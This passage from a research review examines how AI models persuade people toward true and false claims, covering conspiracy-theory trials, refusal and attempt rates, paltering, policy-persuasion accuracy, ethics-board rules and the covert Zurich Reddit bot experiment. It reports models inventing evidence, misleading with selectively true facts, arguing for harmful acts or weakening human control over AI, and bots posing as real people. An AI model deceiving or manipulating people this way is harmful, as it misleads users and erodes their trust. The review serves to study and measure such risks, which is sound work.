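The screen makes the comparison fair, but it may also remove some of what researchers want to measure. Most people have probably heard the theory that NASA faked the moon landings and rejected it, perhaps because the evidence against it is good, so the screen excludes them. The remaining participants are people for whom the available evidence hasn't settled the question, and they may be worse than average at telling a sound argument from an invented one, at least on that theory.

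The result therefore suggests that when people are undecided about a theory and hear only one side from an AI that may lie, they move about as far toward the false answer as toward the true one. It does not support the broader claim that truth has no advantage. The narrower finding is still worrying, because undecided people are the obvious target for anyone spreading a theory. Participants in these two studies were about 59 years old on average, so younger people might respond differently.

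### Is every conspiracy theory false?

Debunking can be treated as the true side only if the theories are false. Of the target claims, 91% were rated false. Some of the rest may be open questions, such as whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory, one of the 18 topics.

The mislabeled claims can't have hidden much of any advantage from arguing for the truth. Suppose the other 9% were all true, and arguing for the truth adds 3 points. Debunking would gain 3 points on 91% of claims and lose 3 on 9%, so its measured advantage would be 0.91 × 3 − 0.09 × 3, or about 2.5 points.

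A harder problem is that in nearly every conversation, the false side said that a secret plot existed and the true side said that it didn't. A plot makes a good story, with villains, motives and suspicious details, while the other side often has to explain why the details mean nothing. If such stories are more persuasive regardless of whether they are true, they could cancel a real advantage of truth. The form of the claims could also favor the true side, since denying a plot may be easier when the official account is widely known.

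Researchers could separate the effect of telling the truth from the effect of arguing for or against a conspiracy by adding real conspiracies, for which the AI arguing in favor is the truthful one. The 2024 questionnaire already included three, one of them about the tobacco industry. If bunking moved unsure people by 16 points on real conspiracies and 12 on imaginary ones, while debunking moved them by 8 and 12, telling the truth would add 4 points whichever side the AI argued. Finding enough people who are unsure about the real ones would be difficult, since only about one believer in eighty named a true theory unprompted.

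## How the model argues for false claims, and when it refuses

In the first two bunking studies, the AI had permission to invent evidence. Without that permission, a false claim is usually harder to argue for than a true one because fewer good facts support it. A model assigned to a false claim can invent evidence, mislead with true facts (which researchers call paltering), argue for the other side, or decline to argue. The truth of a claim therefore affects both the persuader and the audience, and a trial that compares true and false claims measures the two effects together.

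One experiment suggests that the persuader can play a large part. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer two-option questions about science, logic and probability. Each person then got an LLM advisor that always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. Some participants discussed the questions with the advisor, and others saw only a line stating its answer. The figures below show how often people agreed with the advisor after first giving the answer it opposed, among those who never found out which answer was correct.

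| Form of advice | Advisor gives the right answer | Advisor gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |

People found the right answers no more believable than the wrong ones when they saw them without an argument, so the right answers had an advantage only in conversation. But the gap was only 65% to 59% on the first question and grew over the later ones, so people may have been learning how sensible their advisor was as well as judging each argument. Jones and colleagues also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

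### Telling the model to be accurate

In their third bunking study, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. An automated fact-checker gave each checkable statement the model made for its assigned side a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted statements scoring below 40 as false.

| | Study 2, may invent evidence | Study 3, must be accurate |
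|---|---|---|
| Belief change, bunking | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Belief change, debunking | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| False statements, bunking | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False statements, debunking | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Bunking lost about 60% of its effect, while debunking kept most of its strength. The two studies recruited separate samples, and participants in the third study were about eleven years younger on average, so differences between the participants could explain part of the drop. But if the younger sample had been harder to persuade in general, debunking should have weakened by a similar proportion.

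The model also argued for the theory less often. Its attempt rate in the bunking conversations was 85.2%, down from 97% in the second study. In the rest, about 60 conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points (95% interval 7.9 to 21.0). The reported average combines both kinds of conversation:

average effect = attempt rate × effect when attempting + (1 − attempt rate) × effect when not attempting

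4.55 = 0.852 × effect when attempting + 0.148 × (−14.4)

This gives an effect when attempting of about 7.8 points.

Bunking became about 7.4 points less effective between the two studies. By the same numbers, if the model had always argued for the theory, the effect would have fallen from 11.9 to 7.8, a loss of 4.1 points from weaker arguments. The other 3.3 points come from the conversations in which it didn't try. Costello and colleagues attribute the weakening largely to those conversations, but by this count those conversations account for a little less than half of it. The split is approximate, because the model may have given up on the least defensible theories, on which even a model that tried would have persuaded fewer people.

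### Misleading with true statements

When GPT-4o did argue for the theories, it moved people by nearly 8 points, even though only about 6% of its supporting statements were false. Costello and colleagues think it was paltering. It could stress suspicious facts, leave out context, or put true statements side by side so that they implied something untrue.

Suppose a chatbot has to persuade the residents of the invented town that their dam is about to collapse. It could truthfully say that inspectors found forty cracks in the concrete last spring, but omit that the inspectors judged them all harmless. A fact-checker who checked the conversation sentence by sentence would find nothing to correct.

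In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate statements, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third, not far from the averages for all bunking conversations. This fits paltering, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how accurate conversations would be. Some theories have more true but suspicious facts behind them, which may make them both easier to argue for accurately and easier to believe.

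The model also doesn't seem to have run short of claims to make. Across both directions, it made 12.6 relevant, checkable claims per conversation in the second study and 12.0 in the third. The facts available to support a false theory may be less convincing than invented ones.

An accuracy instruction therefore doesn't make a model honest about the target claim. Researchers who use one should still expect some participants to end up with less accurate beliefs than they started with, and they can't infer how many from a high fact-check score.

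### The effect as deployed and the effect when the model tries

When the AI refuses in some conversations, researchers can report two different effects. The effect as deployed, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat estimate, averages over every conversation assigned to an AI arguing for the claim, whatever the AI then did. It estimates what would happen if someone gave this model these instructions and these claims. The effect when the model tries covers only conversations in which the AI tried to argue for the false claim, and measures how much those attempts change people's beliefs. The second effect is more useful for judging the risk from a model with weaker safeguards, including a later version of the same model.

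The average effect alone can't show how often the model tried to persuade people. An average of 4.6 points could come from a model that always tries and moves people 4.6 points toward the claim. It could also come from a model that tries 60% of the time, moving people 17 points toward the claim when it tries and 14 points away when it doesn't.

Only the effect as deployed keeps the full protection of random assignment. The model's choice to argue comes after the assignment and depends on the claim, so the conversations with an attempt may concern a different mix of claims. Suppose half of the theories in a trial are fairly plausible and half are absurd:

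| Theories | Belief change, bunking | Belief change, debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible half | 10 | 8 |
| Absurd half | No attempt | 16 |

On the plausible theories, the only ones argued from both sides, bunking did better than debunking by 2 points. Across all the theories, debunking averages 12 points and bunking averages 10 when the model argues for the theory, but this difference doesn't establish an advantage for truth because the two averages cover different sets of theories.

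Costello and colleagues dealt with this by also labeling each conversation by whether the model would have attempted the opposite instruction. They could then compare bunking attempts with debunking conversations about theories the model would have been willing to promote. In the third study, this left 740 of the 818 conversations and gave a truth advantage of 3.1 points (0.1 to 6.1), compared with 6.4 across all 818. So roughly half of the advantage with the model as deployed depended on it not arguing for some of the theories. The 3.1-point estimate is exploratory, and its interval only just excludes zero.

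The choice of claims also affects how closely a trial measures the model's effect when it tries to persuade. Before their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues dropped the six questions on which the model had most often conceded to the participant. On the remaining questions, the agreement rate for GPT-5, meaning the share of people who ended with the answer it argued for, was 78% when that answer was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The dropped questions probably had wrong answers that are hard to defend. Leaving them out brings the result closer to the effect when the model tries, and may well have reduced the advantage of arguing for the right answer.

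The truth advantage may also depend on the persuader's skill. Human advisors in the same experiment had agreement rates of 65% for right answers and 33% for wrong ones. This gap was about twice as large as GPT-5's, although the two did not differ significantly.

### Four newer models, four results

The fourth bunking study randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models, all among the most advanced at the time. The models had their developers' usual safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence.

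| Model | Attempt rate, bunking | Belief change, bunking | False statements, bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. Someone who used it to spread a conspiracy theory would, on average, have lowered people's belief in it. If GPT-5.2 raised belief by 20 points when it did try, about as much as Claude and Grok did, its other conversations must have lowered belief by about 23 points on average. Even if its attempts had no effect, the other conversations must have lowered belief by about 18 points.

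When the researchers assigned the other models to debunk, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Subtracting each model's bunking effect from its debunking effect gives a truth advantage of −6.1 points for Claude, −2.4 for Grok and 9.2 for Gemini. The published intervals imply rough ranges of −11.5 to −0.7 for Claude, −8.1 to 3.3 for Grok and 1.5 to 16.9 for Gemini.

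So a trial of Claude alone would have found an advantage for the false side, and a trial of Gemini alone would have found the opposite. Drift in the ratings can't explain this difference, because it would affect each model's figure by the same amount. Some of the difference may be chance, since there were only about 160 people for each model and direction. Google also upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro during the study, so the Gemini figures mix two versions.

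The shares of false statements are large partly because most of the theories were false and the fact-checker scored assertions of the theory itself as well as the evidence offered for it. Each assertion of a false theory would count as a false statement even if the model invented nothing.

Among the three models that mostly complied, Claude had the smallest share of false statements and the largest bunking effect, while Gemini had the largest share and the smallest effect. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, and these three also differ in many other ways.

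### What people would post

Participants in the fourth study also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Costello and colleagues counted a rating above 50 as willingness to share. They used mock posts to avoid causing people to publish conspiracy theories.

After debunking, the share of participants willing to share a post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to share one against it rose by 22.2. After bunking, willingness to share a post in favor rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, it fell by 20.8 points.

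The researchers weighted each post's stance by the person's willingness to share it. On this measure, debunking had roughly three times the effect of bunking when the models complied, and 28 times the effect across everyone in the study. Both ratios are correct, but the second is so large mainly because GPT-5.2's refusals brought the average bunking effect, which is the denominator, close to zero. A difference in points would be safer to report.

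Refusals can't explain the first ratio, so there seems to be a real gap between what people came to believe and what they were willing to post. The gap remained among people whose belief hadn't moved toward the AI's side. One plausible reason is that sharing a false story can damage a person's reputation, so people want to be surer of a theory before they post it. The consent form may have added to this caution, because it warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. The size of the truth advantage in this study depends on which outcome is measured, and the belief ratings from the models that complied show little or no advantage.

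### Measuring attempts without human participants

Researchers can test whether a model will argue for a claim before they recruit participants. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE) for this purpose in *It's the Thought that Counts*. They define an attempt as any text with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds.

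The model under test is told to persuade a user of a statement. Another LLM plays the user, who starts out strongly opposed, with a belief in the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third LLM judges whether each of the persuader's messages contains an attempt to persuade, and a fourth checks for explicit refusals. These checks distinguish attempts and refusals from answers that do neither, such as a neutral discussion of the topic. The evaluation has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and acts that nearly everyone would call harmful.

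The open test collection Inspect Evals includes its own version of the evaluation, which its contributors ran in March 2026. Inspect Evals' *APE* gives these attempt rates for the first message, all for models that their developers have since superseded:

| Type of topic | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 100% | 79% | 13% |
| Controversial issues | 99% | 96% | 61% |
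| Weakening human control over AI | 98% | 93% | 20% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 10% | 3% | 0% |

All three models tried to persuade nearly every time when the topic was a harmless fact or opinion. If researchers used o4-mini to compare a harmless fact with a conspiracy theory, the model would not try to persuade in most of its conversations about the theory. Researchers could then infer little from a small average effect about how readily people believe the theory.

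Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for clearly harmful acts, and refused on 15–20% of the topics about conspiracy theories and human control. Gemini 3 Pro argued for nearly everything, including the harmful acts. How often it argued for those acts ranged from about 25% to about 90% of the time, depending on how much reasoning the researchers had it do before answering, while the other two models stayed near zero at every setting.

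These results don't carry over well from one type of claim, or one model version, to another. On the clearly harmful topics, Claude attempted persuasion far less often than Gemini, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the higher attempt rate of the two in the fourth bunking study. GPT-5.1 argued for most conspiracy theories in the simulation, while GPT-5.2 argued for about a fifth of them with real participants. The difference could come from the new version, the wording of the instructions, or the theories themselves, since the participants chose ones they found half-plausible.

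A model can change while keeping the same name. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a newsletter from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer harmful attempts after FAR.AI showed its results to the developers. A trial should therefore record the exact version, settings and instructions, and measure the attempt rate on its own claims.

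The automated judge makes mistakes too. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three human coders on 84% of messages. The sample deliberately included many borderline messages and left out obvious refusals, so agreement on ordinary conversations is probably higher. But when Kowal and colleagues swapped in other models as the judge or the simulated user, GPT-4o's attempt rate on clearly harmful topics ranged from 56% to 74%. If the judge mistakes some non-attempts for attempts, the decomposition will probably underestimate the effect when the model does attempt to persuade.

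The bunking studies classified each conversation by the model's first substantive message, but in simulated ten-round conversations, attempts became less common as the discussion drifted. A conversation classified as an attempt may therefore contain several messages that don't argue for anything.

### Accuracy when the claim is about policy

In their British trials on policy claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make the models' statements less accurate. They counted a statement as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100. The bunking studies used a different cutoff, so the percentages of accurate statements aren't directly comparable.

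The most persuasive of the eight instructions told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. With this instruction, 62% of the statements by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

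How the models were built and trained also made a difference:

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate statements (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

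The last two rows are for open models that the researchers trained themselves. Training on successful conversations improved accuracy without making the models detectably more persuasive, so accuracy and persuasiveness don't always move in opposite directions.

Persuasion seems to depend more on the amount of information than on whether it is false. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and after accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate ones had any further effect. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the trials with university researchers, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may run out of reliable facts as they say more and then fall back on weaker material.

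The figures for the most persuasive combinations of model and method fit that suggestion. Those conversations contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, and 29.7% of these were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6, and 16.0% were inaccurate. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, and 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. About a third of the extra claims were inaccurate, twice the share in the average conversation.

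Later experiments also suggest that the number of facts matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limiting the AI to replies of human length and speed cut its effect by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5) and eliminated its lead over coached expert debaters. But the limit made the replies slower and shorter as well as reducing the number of facts. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain of 1.0 point was not significant (−0.5 to 2.5). At 0.3 points per claim, we would expect a gain of only about half a point, which the trial was too small to detect.

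Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of falsehood more directly by telling one model to use made-up information. Persuasion did not rise significantly, and if anything fell by 0.7 points. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate statements by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from lying. A stronger test would randomly assign the AI to use accurate or invented claims, keep the number of claims the same, and create a much larger difference in accuracy between the groups.

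## Which claims ethics boards allow

An AI that may invent evidence will probably leave some participants believing something false, at least until the researchers correct them. At most universities, a committee must review a trial like this before it starts. In the United States this committee is an institutional review board (IRB), which can approve a study, demand changes or turn it down. Boards consider how much harm the study could do, what participants agree to beforehand, whether any deception is necessary, what participants learn afterwards, and whether the knowledge is worth the risk. The target claim affects all of these, but boards don't work from a list of permitted claims.

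### The US rules

The main US rules on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, cover studies that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. Many universities also apply them to the rest of their research, but they often don't cover a trial that a company funds itself. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), contains the full wording. HHS updated its version of the rules in October 2024 without substantive amendments, according to the Federal Register (2024).

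The central test is whether a study involves more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal if the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort the study might cause are "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine examinations.

It isn't clear how to apply this test to false claims, because the result depends on which part of daily life a board compares the trial with. Most people with a phone come across false claims every day, so a board that compares the trial with scrolling through social media may conclude that one more adds nothing to the risks of daily life. A board that compares it with an ordinary conversation will find it riskier, because few people spend ten minutes a day with an AI that argues tirelessly and has been instructed to deceive them about one particular thing.

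Some studies are exempt from most of the rules, and the exemption that best fits a persuasion trial is for "benign behavioral interventions". The participants must be adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. If the researchers deceive participants about the nature or purposes of the research, the exemption applies only if participants agreed beforehand to take part in a study that would mislead them about, or keep them unaware of, its nature or purposes.

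HHS's *Attachment B* (2017), a set of nonbinding recommendations from a federal advisory committee, interprets "brief" in this exemption as between a few minutes and a few hours on a single day. One of its examples is a study that plays music every night for two weeks to nursing home patients who have agreed to it. The music is harmless, but the study isn't exempt because it goes on too long. By the same reasoning, a trial in which a chatbot argues for a claim every evening for two weeks would need a review even if the claim were trivial.

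Two other examples concern deception. In one, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey after being told that they will learn some things about the study only at the end. The researchers then vary whether the bill suggests a tip. The committee considered this study exempt. In the other, students agree to use a simulated dating app, knowing that the researchers are withholding some of the study's goals and methods, and a supposed date rejects each of them. The committee did not consider this study exempt because it thought many students would feel ashamed or humiliated, both when they were rejected and when they learned the truth. The second example matters for persuasion trials because some people may find it humiliating to learn that a chatbot has fooled them, even though the researchers tell them for their own good.

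A study that isn't exempt normally needs informed consent, which includes explaining its purpose and any reasonably foreseeable risks. A board can let researchers leave parts of this out, or skip consent altogether, only if:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk
- the researchers could not practicably do it otherwise
- the change won't harm participants' rights or welfare
- participants get further relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate

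A further condition covers studies that use identifiable private information.

These rules make it hard to run trials of dangerous claims. US law allows studies with more than minimal risk, but researchers have to describe the risks to participants in advance. If participants might come to believe something false about their medicine, researchers have to warn them in the consent form. Participants who have read the warning will probably distrust what the chatbot says about medicine, so the trial will no longer measure how persuasive it is to people who haven't been warned.

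The board also weighs a study's risks to participants against its benefits and the importance of the knowledge it may produce. The board isn't supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge. So if a trial found an especially effective way to spread lies, the board could count the finding as important knowledge in the trial's favor, but shouldn't count the possibility that propagandists would use it.

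### The psychologists' code

Under standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which binds the association's members, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

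Participants' right to withdraw their data could bias the results of a persuasion trial. If the people who moved furthest toward a false claim are the most embarrassed about it, they may be the most likely to withdraw, which would make the measured effect too small. Researchers should therefore report how many people withdrew from each group.

Whether a trial meets the second condition, that no honest alternative is feasible, depends on its purpose. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot can talk people out of a conspiracy theory don't need it to lie. But a trial that tests whether AI is more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones must include some false claims for the AI to defend.

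### Four claims of rising risk

The table applies these rules to four target claims. In each case, the AI argues for the claim in one conversation with a paid adult volunteer, who gets a correction afterwards. The last column is a prediction based on the rules and the few public decisions, and boards may well decide differently.

| Target claim | What a convinced person might do | Likely decision in the US |
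|---|---|---|
| Mount Kilimanjaro is in Kenya (it is in Tanzania) | Get a quiz question wrong | Exempt, if participants agree to be misled |
| The federal minimum wage should rise to $15 | Vote or campaign differently | Exempt |
| NASA staged the moon landings | Repeat the theory, trust officials less | Exempt or a light review, with a warning and a correction |
| People with high blood pressure can stop taking their tablets once they feel well | Stop taking the tablets | Full review and probably refusal |

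The last claim is false and dangerous, because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms and people can feel well while they still have it. Suppose a trial recruits 1,000 adults, 300 of whom take these tablets, and the AI convinces 30 of those 300. If the correction fails for 3 of the 30, those 3 go home believing that they can stop taking the tablets. With the Kilimanjaro claim, the AI could convince all 1,000 people and every correction could fail without anyone coming to harm.

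These claims differ mainly in how easily someone could act on them and what would happen if they did. People have few ways to act on the moon-landing theory, though it is just as false as the claim about tablets and they may believe it more passionately.

An action caused by a trial isn't necessarily objectionable. Participants in the British petition trials could sign real petitions, while Costello and colleagues used only mock social media posts. Signing a petition is an ordinary political act on a question with no correct answer, but a real post supporting a false theory would mislead other people who never agreed to take part.

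The rules deal poorly with harm to people outside the trial. A participant who doesn't take blood pressure tablets might still tell her father that he can stop taking his, so screening out everyone who takes them would reduce the danger without removing it. Boards have to weigh risks "to subjects", and the father isn't one. The Common Rule mentions risks to others only in connection with unanticipated problems, which institutions must report. A careful board would probably consider the father anyway, but the rule on weighing risks doesn't clearly require it.

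The Common Rule requires extra safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners and people with impaired decision-making capacity. But people who are capable of refusing to take part can still be especially at risk from a particular claim. A theory about secret government surveillance might amuse most people but badly frighten someone who already has paranoia. The advisory committee recommended checking whether a study could harm or offend any prospective participant, which covers this kind of vulnerability as well.

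Boards also have to predict how long a false belief will last, because the exemption rules out significant lasting harm. In the debunking trials, the effect of a single conversation was still there two months later, so boards probably shouldn't assume that a false belief will fade by itself. We don't know whether false beliefs last as long. Costello and colleagues corrected participants before they left if they had tried to convince them of a conspiracy theory, and finding out would mean leaving some people misled for weeks.

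A disputed policy can be harder to approve than a conspiracy theory, so the ranking in the table isn't fixed. For example, an AI that argues against letting transgender people choose their restroom might offend or distress transgender participants, and the exemption doesn't apply if the researchers have reason to expect that. A conspiracy theory that blames an ethnic group raises the same problem and could also lead participants to treat members of that group worse. In the trial on antisemitic theories, Rabb and colleagues had the AI argue only against those theories.

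The conversations in a policy trial can also expose people to false statements. In the British trials on policy claims, the average conversation contained about one inaccurate statement. Some could concern practical matters, such as who qualifies for a benefit. A board could easily overlook this if it treats policy claims as safe because they are neither true nor false.

### What boards have allowed

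The most relevant precedent is the set of four trials in which Costello and colleagues had AI models argue for conspiracy theories. MIT's Committee on the Use of Humans as Experimental Subjects deemed all four exempt. The consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations were short, with a median of 5 to 10 minutes, and everyone assigned to an AI that argued for a theory got a corrective debriefing.

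This exemption is a weaker precedent than it may look, because it doesn't show that MIT's committee considered the danger of promoting conspiracy theories at length and found it acceptable. An exemption is a finding that a study falls into a low-risk category, so the board doesn't have to weigh risk against knowledge as it usually would. The exemption itself doesn't require a corrective debriefing either. The advisory committee said only that researchers should consider one where appropriate.

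The committee also couldn't have known which claims the AI would argue for, because each participant named their own theory after the study had begun. Screening for unsure participants wouldn't exclude a theory that someone might act on, such as one about a vaccine. In one conversation, an unsure participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 out of 100, and the participant began calling for people to stand up to those in power. The rating fell to 10 after the correction. Researchers who let participants choose the claims could add an automatic check for those about health or violence, and a board could require one.

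The quiz trials by Jones and colleagues resemble the Kilimanjaro example, because the LLM sometimes argued for wrong answers. An IRB approved the research. The consent form for the first experiment told participants, who were psychology undergraduates, that the study needed some deception and that they would be fully debriefed at the end.

The MIT consent form warns people about false statements by the chatbot, while the quiz form warns them about deception by the researchers. The exemption's condition concerns deception about the nature or purposes of the research, so the quiz wording fits it more closely. If participants know that they are talking to an AI and that it may be wrong, its false statements arguably don't mislead them about the research. But a person who reads that information "might not be accurate" may expect ordinary chatbot mistakes and not realize that the researchers told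 the AI to invent evidence.

A more detailed consent form helps participants understand what they are agreeing to, but it also serves as a stronger warning against the AI. The quiz wording seems a good compromise, because participants learn that there will be deception but not where.

Companies also set their own limits. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that studying persuasion "in the wild" might require experiments with AI-generated disinformation campaigns, which would create unacceptably dangerous and unethical risks of real-world harm. Yet its own study let Claude invent evidence for some of the arguments. The company evidently accepted showing false arguments to volunteers who had agreed to rate them, but not running disinformation campaigns on the public. This was the company's judgement and doesn't show what an ethics board would have decided.

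### The experiment on r/changemyview

The best-known dispute over an AI persuasion experiment involved r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to write replies there without telling anyone. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments over about four months. The forum's moderators told its users about the experiment in April 2025. The dispute had little to do with false target claims.

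Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes replies posted from accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologized, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible.

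According to Swissinfo, the researchers had presented the plan to the university's ethics committee a year earlier, in April 2024, as one of four studies and the only one that involved AI bots. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules, but they did neither. The university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions are "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

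The Zurich ethics committee identified the main problems in advance but could only advise the researchers to fix them. US boards have much more power. Under the Common Rule, university officials can't approve a study that the board has rejected, though they can block one it has approved. The board can also suspend a study that departs from its requirements.

Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the university's ethics board had approved arguments based on values. The researchers then switched to personalized replies, for which they used AI to guess each user's age, race, gender, politics and location, without asking the board to approve the change. US boards must have written procedures to ensure that researchers report such changes promptly and get approval before making them.

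After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication. It said that the project had yielded important insights and that risks such as trauma were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen and said the forum's reaction showed that it had caused harm. The researchers later decided not to publish, and Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands against them. Retraction Watch reported that the ethics committee was moving to a stricter review process.

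The experiment couldn't have been exempt in the US, because the forum's users never agreed to take part. The advisory committee gives a similar example, in which researchers change the timing of a pedestrian signal and film people who don't know about the study. The Zurich researchers would have needed a waiver of consent. They could have argued that the risk was minimal, since the users had asked for counterarguments and often argue with strangers. But users of a forum that bans AI-generated comments don't ordinarily encounter an AI that poses as a rape survivor and tailors its arguments to their race and politics. A board would also have had trouble finding that the experiment didn't harm the users' rights.

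It is less clear whether the researchers could practicably have run the experiment another way. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. Neither option would have shown how people respond to an AI they take for a fellow user. The moderators would probably have refused a secret experiment, but that would have been a decision by the people responsible for the forum, and researchers can't treat it as a mere practical obstacle.

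The users had chosen the target claims themselves and wanted to hear the other side, so the choice of claims was fairly harmless. People objected to the lack of consent and the false identities. A trial of the Kilimanjaro claim could provoke similar anger if researchers ran it secretly on a forum for teachers.

### Refusals that nobody sees

All of this evidence is lopsided, because researchers publish the studies that boards approved and rarely mention the ones that boards refused. US boards have to give researchers written reasons for a refusal, and their minutes must include the vote and the basis for any changes they required. Institutions keep these records for at least three years, and federal officials can inspect them, but the Common Rule doesn't require anyone to publish them.

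Published trials don't show how often ethics boards refuse dangerous claims. If researchers proposed trials of 20 dangerous health claims and boards approved two, readers would see only the two published trials and might conclude that boards allow such claims. If boards approved none, readers would see no trials, just as they would if nobody had proposed any. Many researchers probably drop a risky claim before applying, or change it after talking informally with the board's staff, and neither decision leaves a refusal on record.

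We can therefore be fairly confident that boards accept false answers to quiz questions, and that at least one board accepted arguments for conspiracy theories with a warning and a correction. Beyond that, we can only guess where the limit is, and it may vary a lot between universities. Boards could help by publishing short anonymous summaries of the persuasion trials they refused or changed, including the target claim and the reason for the decision.

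### The cost of caution

If boards turn down the most dangerous claims, trials will measure AI persuasion mainly on claims that matter less. People who want to spread health falsehoods don't need a board's permission, so they could learn what works before researchers do. Results from safer claims may not carry over to dangerous ones. People might check a claim about their own medicine more carefully than one about the moon landings, or fear might make them easier to convince. Models may also refuse to argue for dangerous claims more often. The Zurich researchers used a version of this argument when they defended breaking the forum's rules, and the Common Rule tells boards to consider how important the knowledge is.

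One reply is that the participants bear the risk while the benefit goes mostly to others. A person who stops taking her medication because of a trial gains nothing from a more accurate estimate of AI persuasion. She could knowingly accept that risk, but a warning clear enough for informed consent would spoil the measurement.

A study can also address an important question without answering it. Pursuit criticizes the Reddit experiment for lacking controls for bots, trolls and deleted posts. The experiment measured success by the mark that users award to a comment that changed their view, rather than by ratings of belief before and after. It therefore produced fairly weak evidence, while taking away users' right to refuse.

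Much of what developers need to know doesn't require dangerous trials. They can use simulated users to measure how often a model will argue for a harmful claim, and researchers can test substitute claims that resemble dangerous ones but that nobody can act on. A company deciding whether its chatbot should argue against prescribed medicine doesn't need to know whether the chatbot would convince 5% of patients or 15%, because the company should prevent such arguments in either case.

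The case for caution seems stronger for health claims like the one about tablets, but caution also limits what researchers can learn. Policymakers who want to compare the danger of AI health misinformation with that of other threats would need to know whether people become more careful when their own health is at stake, and trials of safer claims can't fully show this.

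## Ways to limit harm when testing false claims

When researchers have an AI argue for conspiracy theories, they usually promise to correct the people it misleads. This protects participants only if the correction removes the false belief. Researchers can also mislead fewer people, or choose claims so unimportant that a lasting false belief would do no harm.

### Correcting people before they leave

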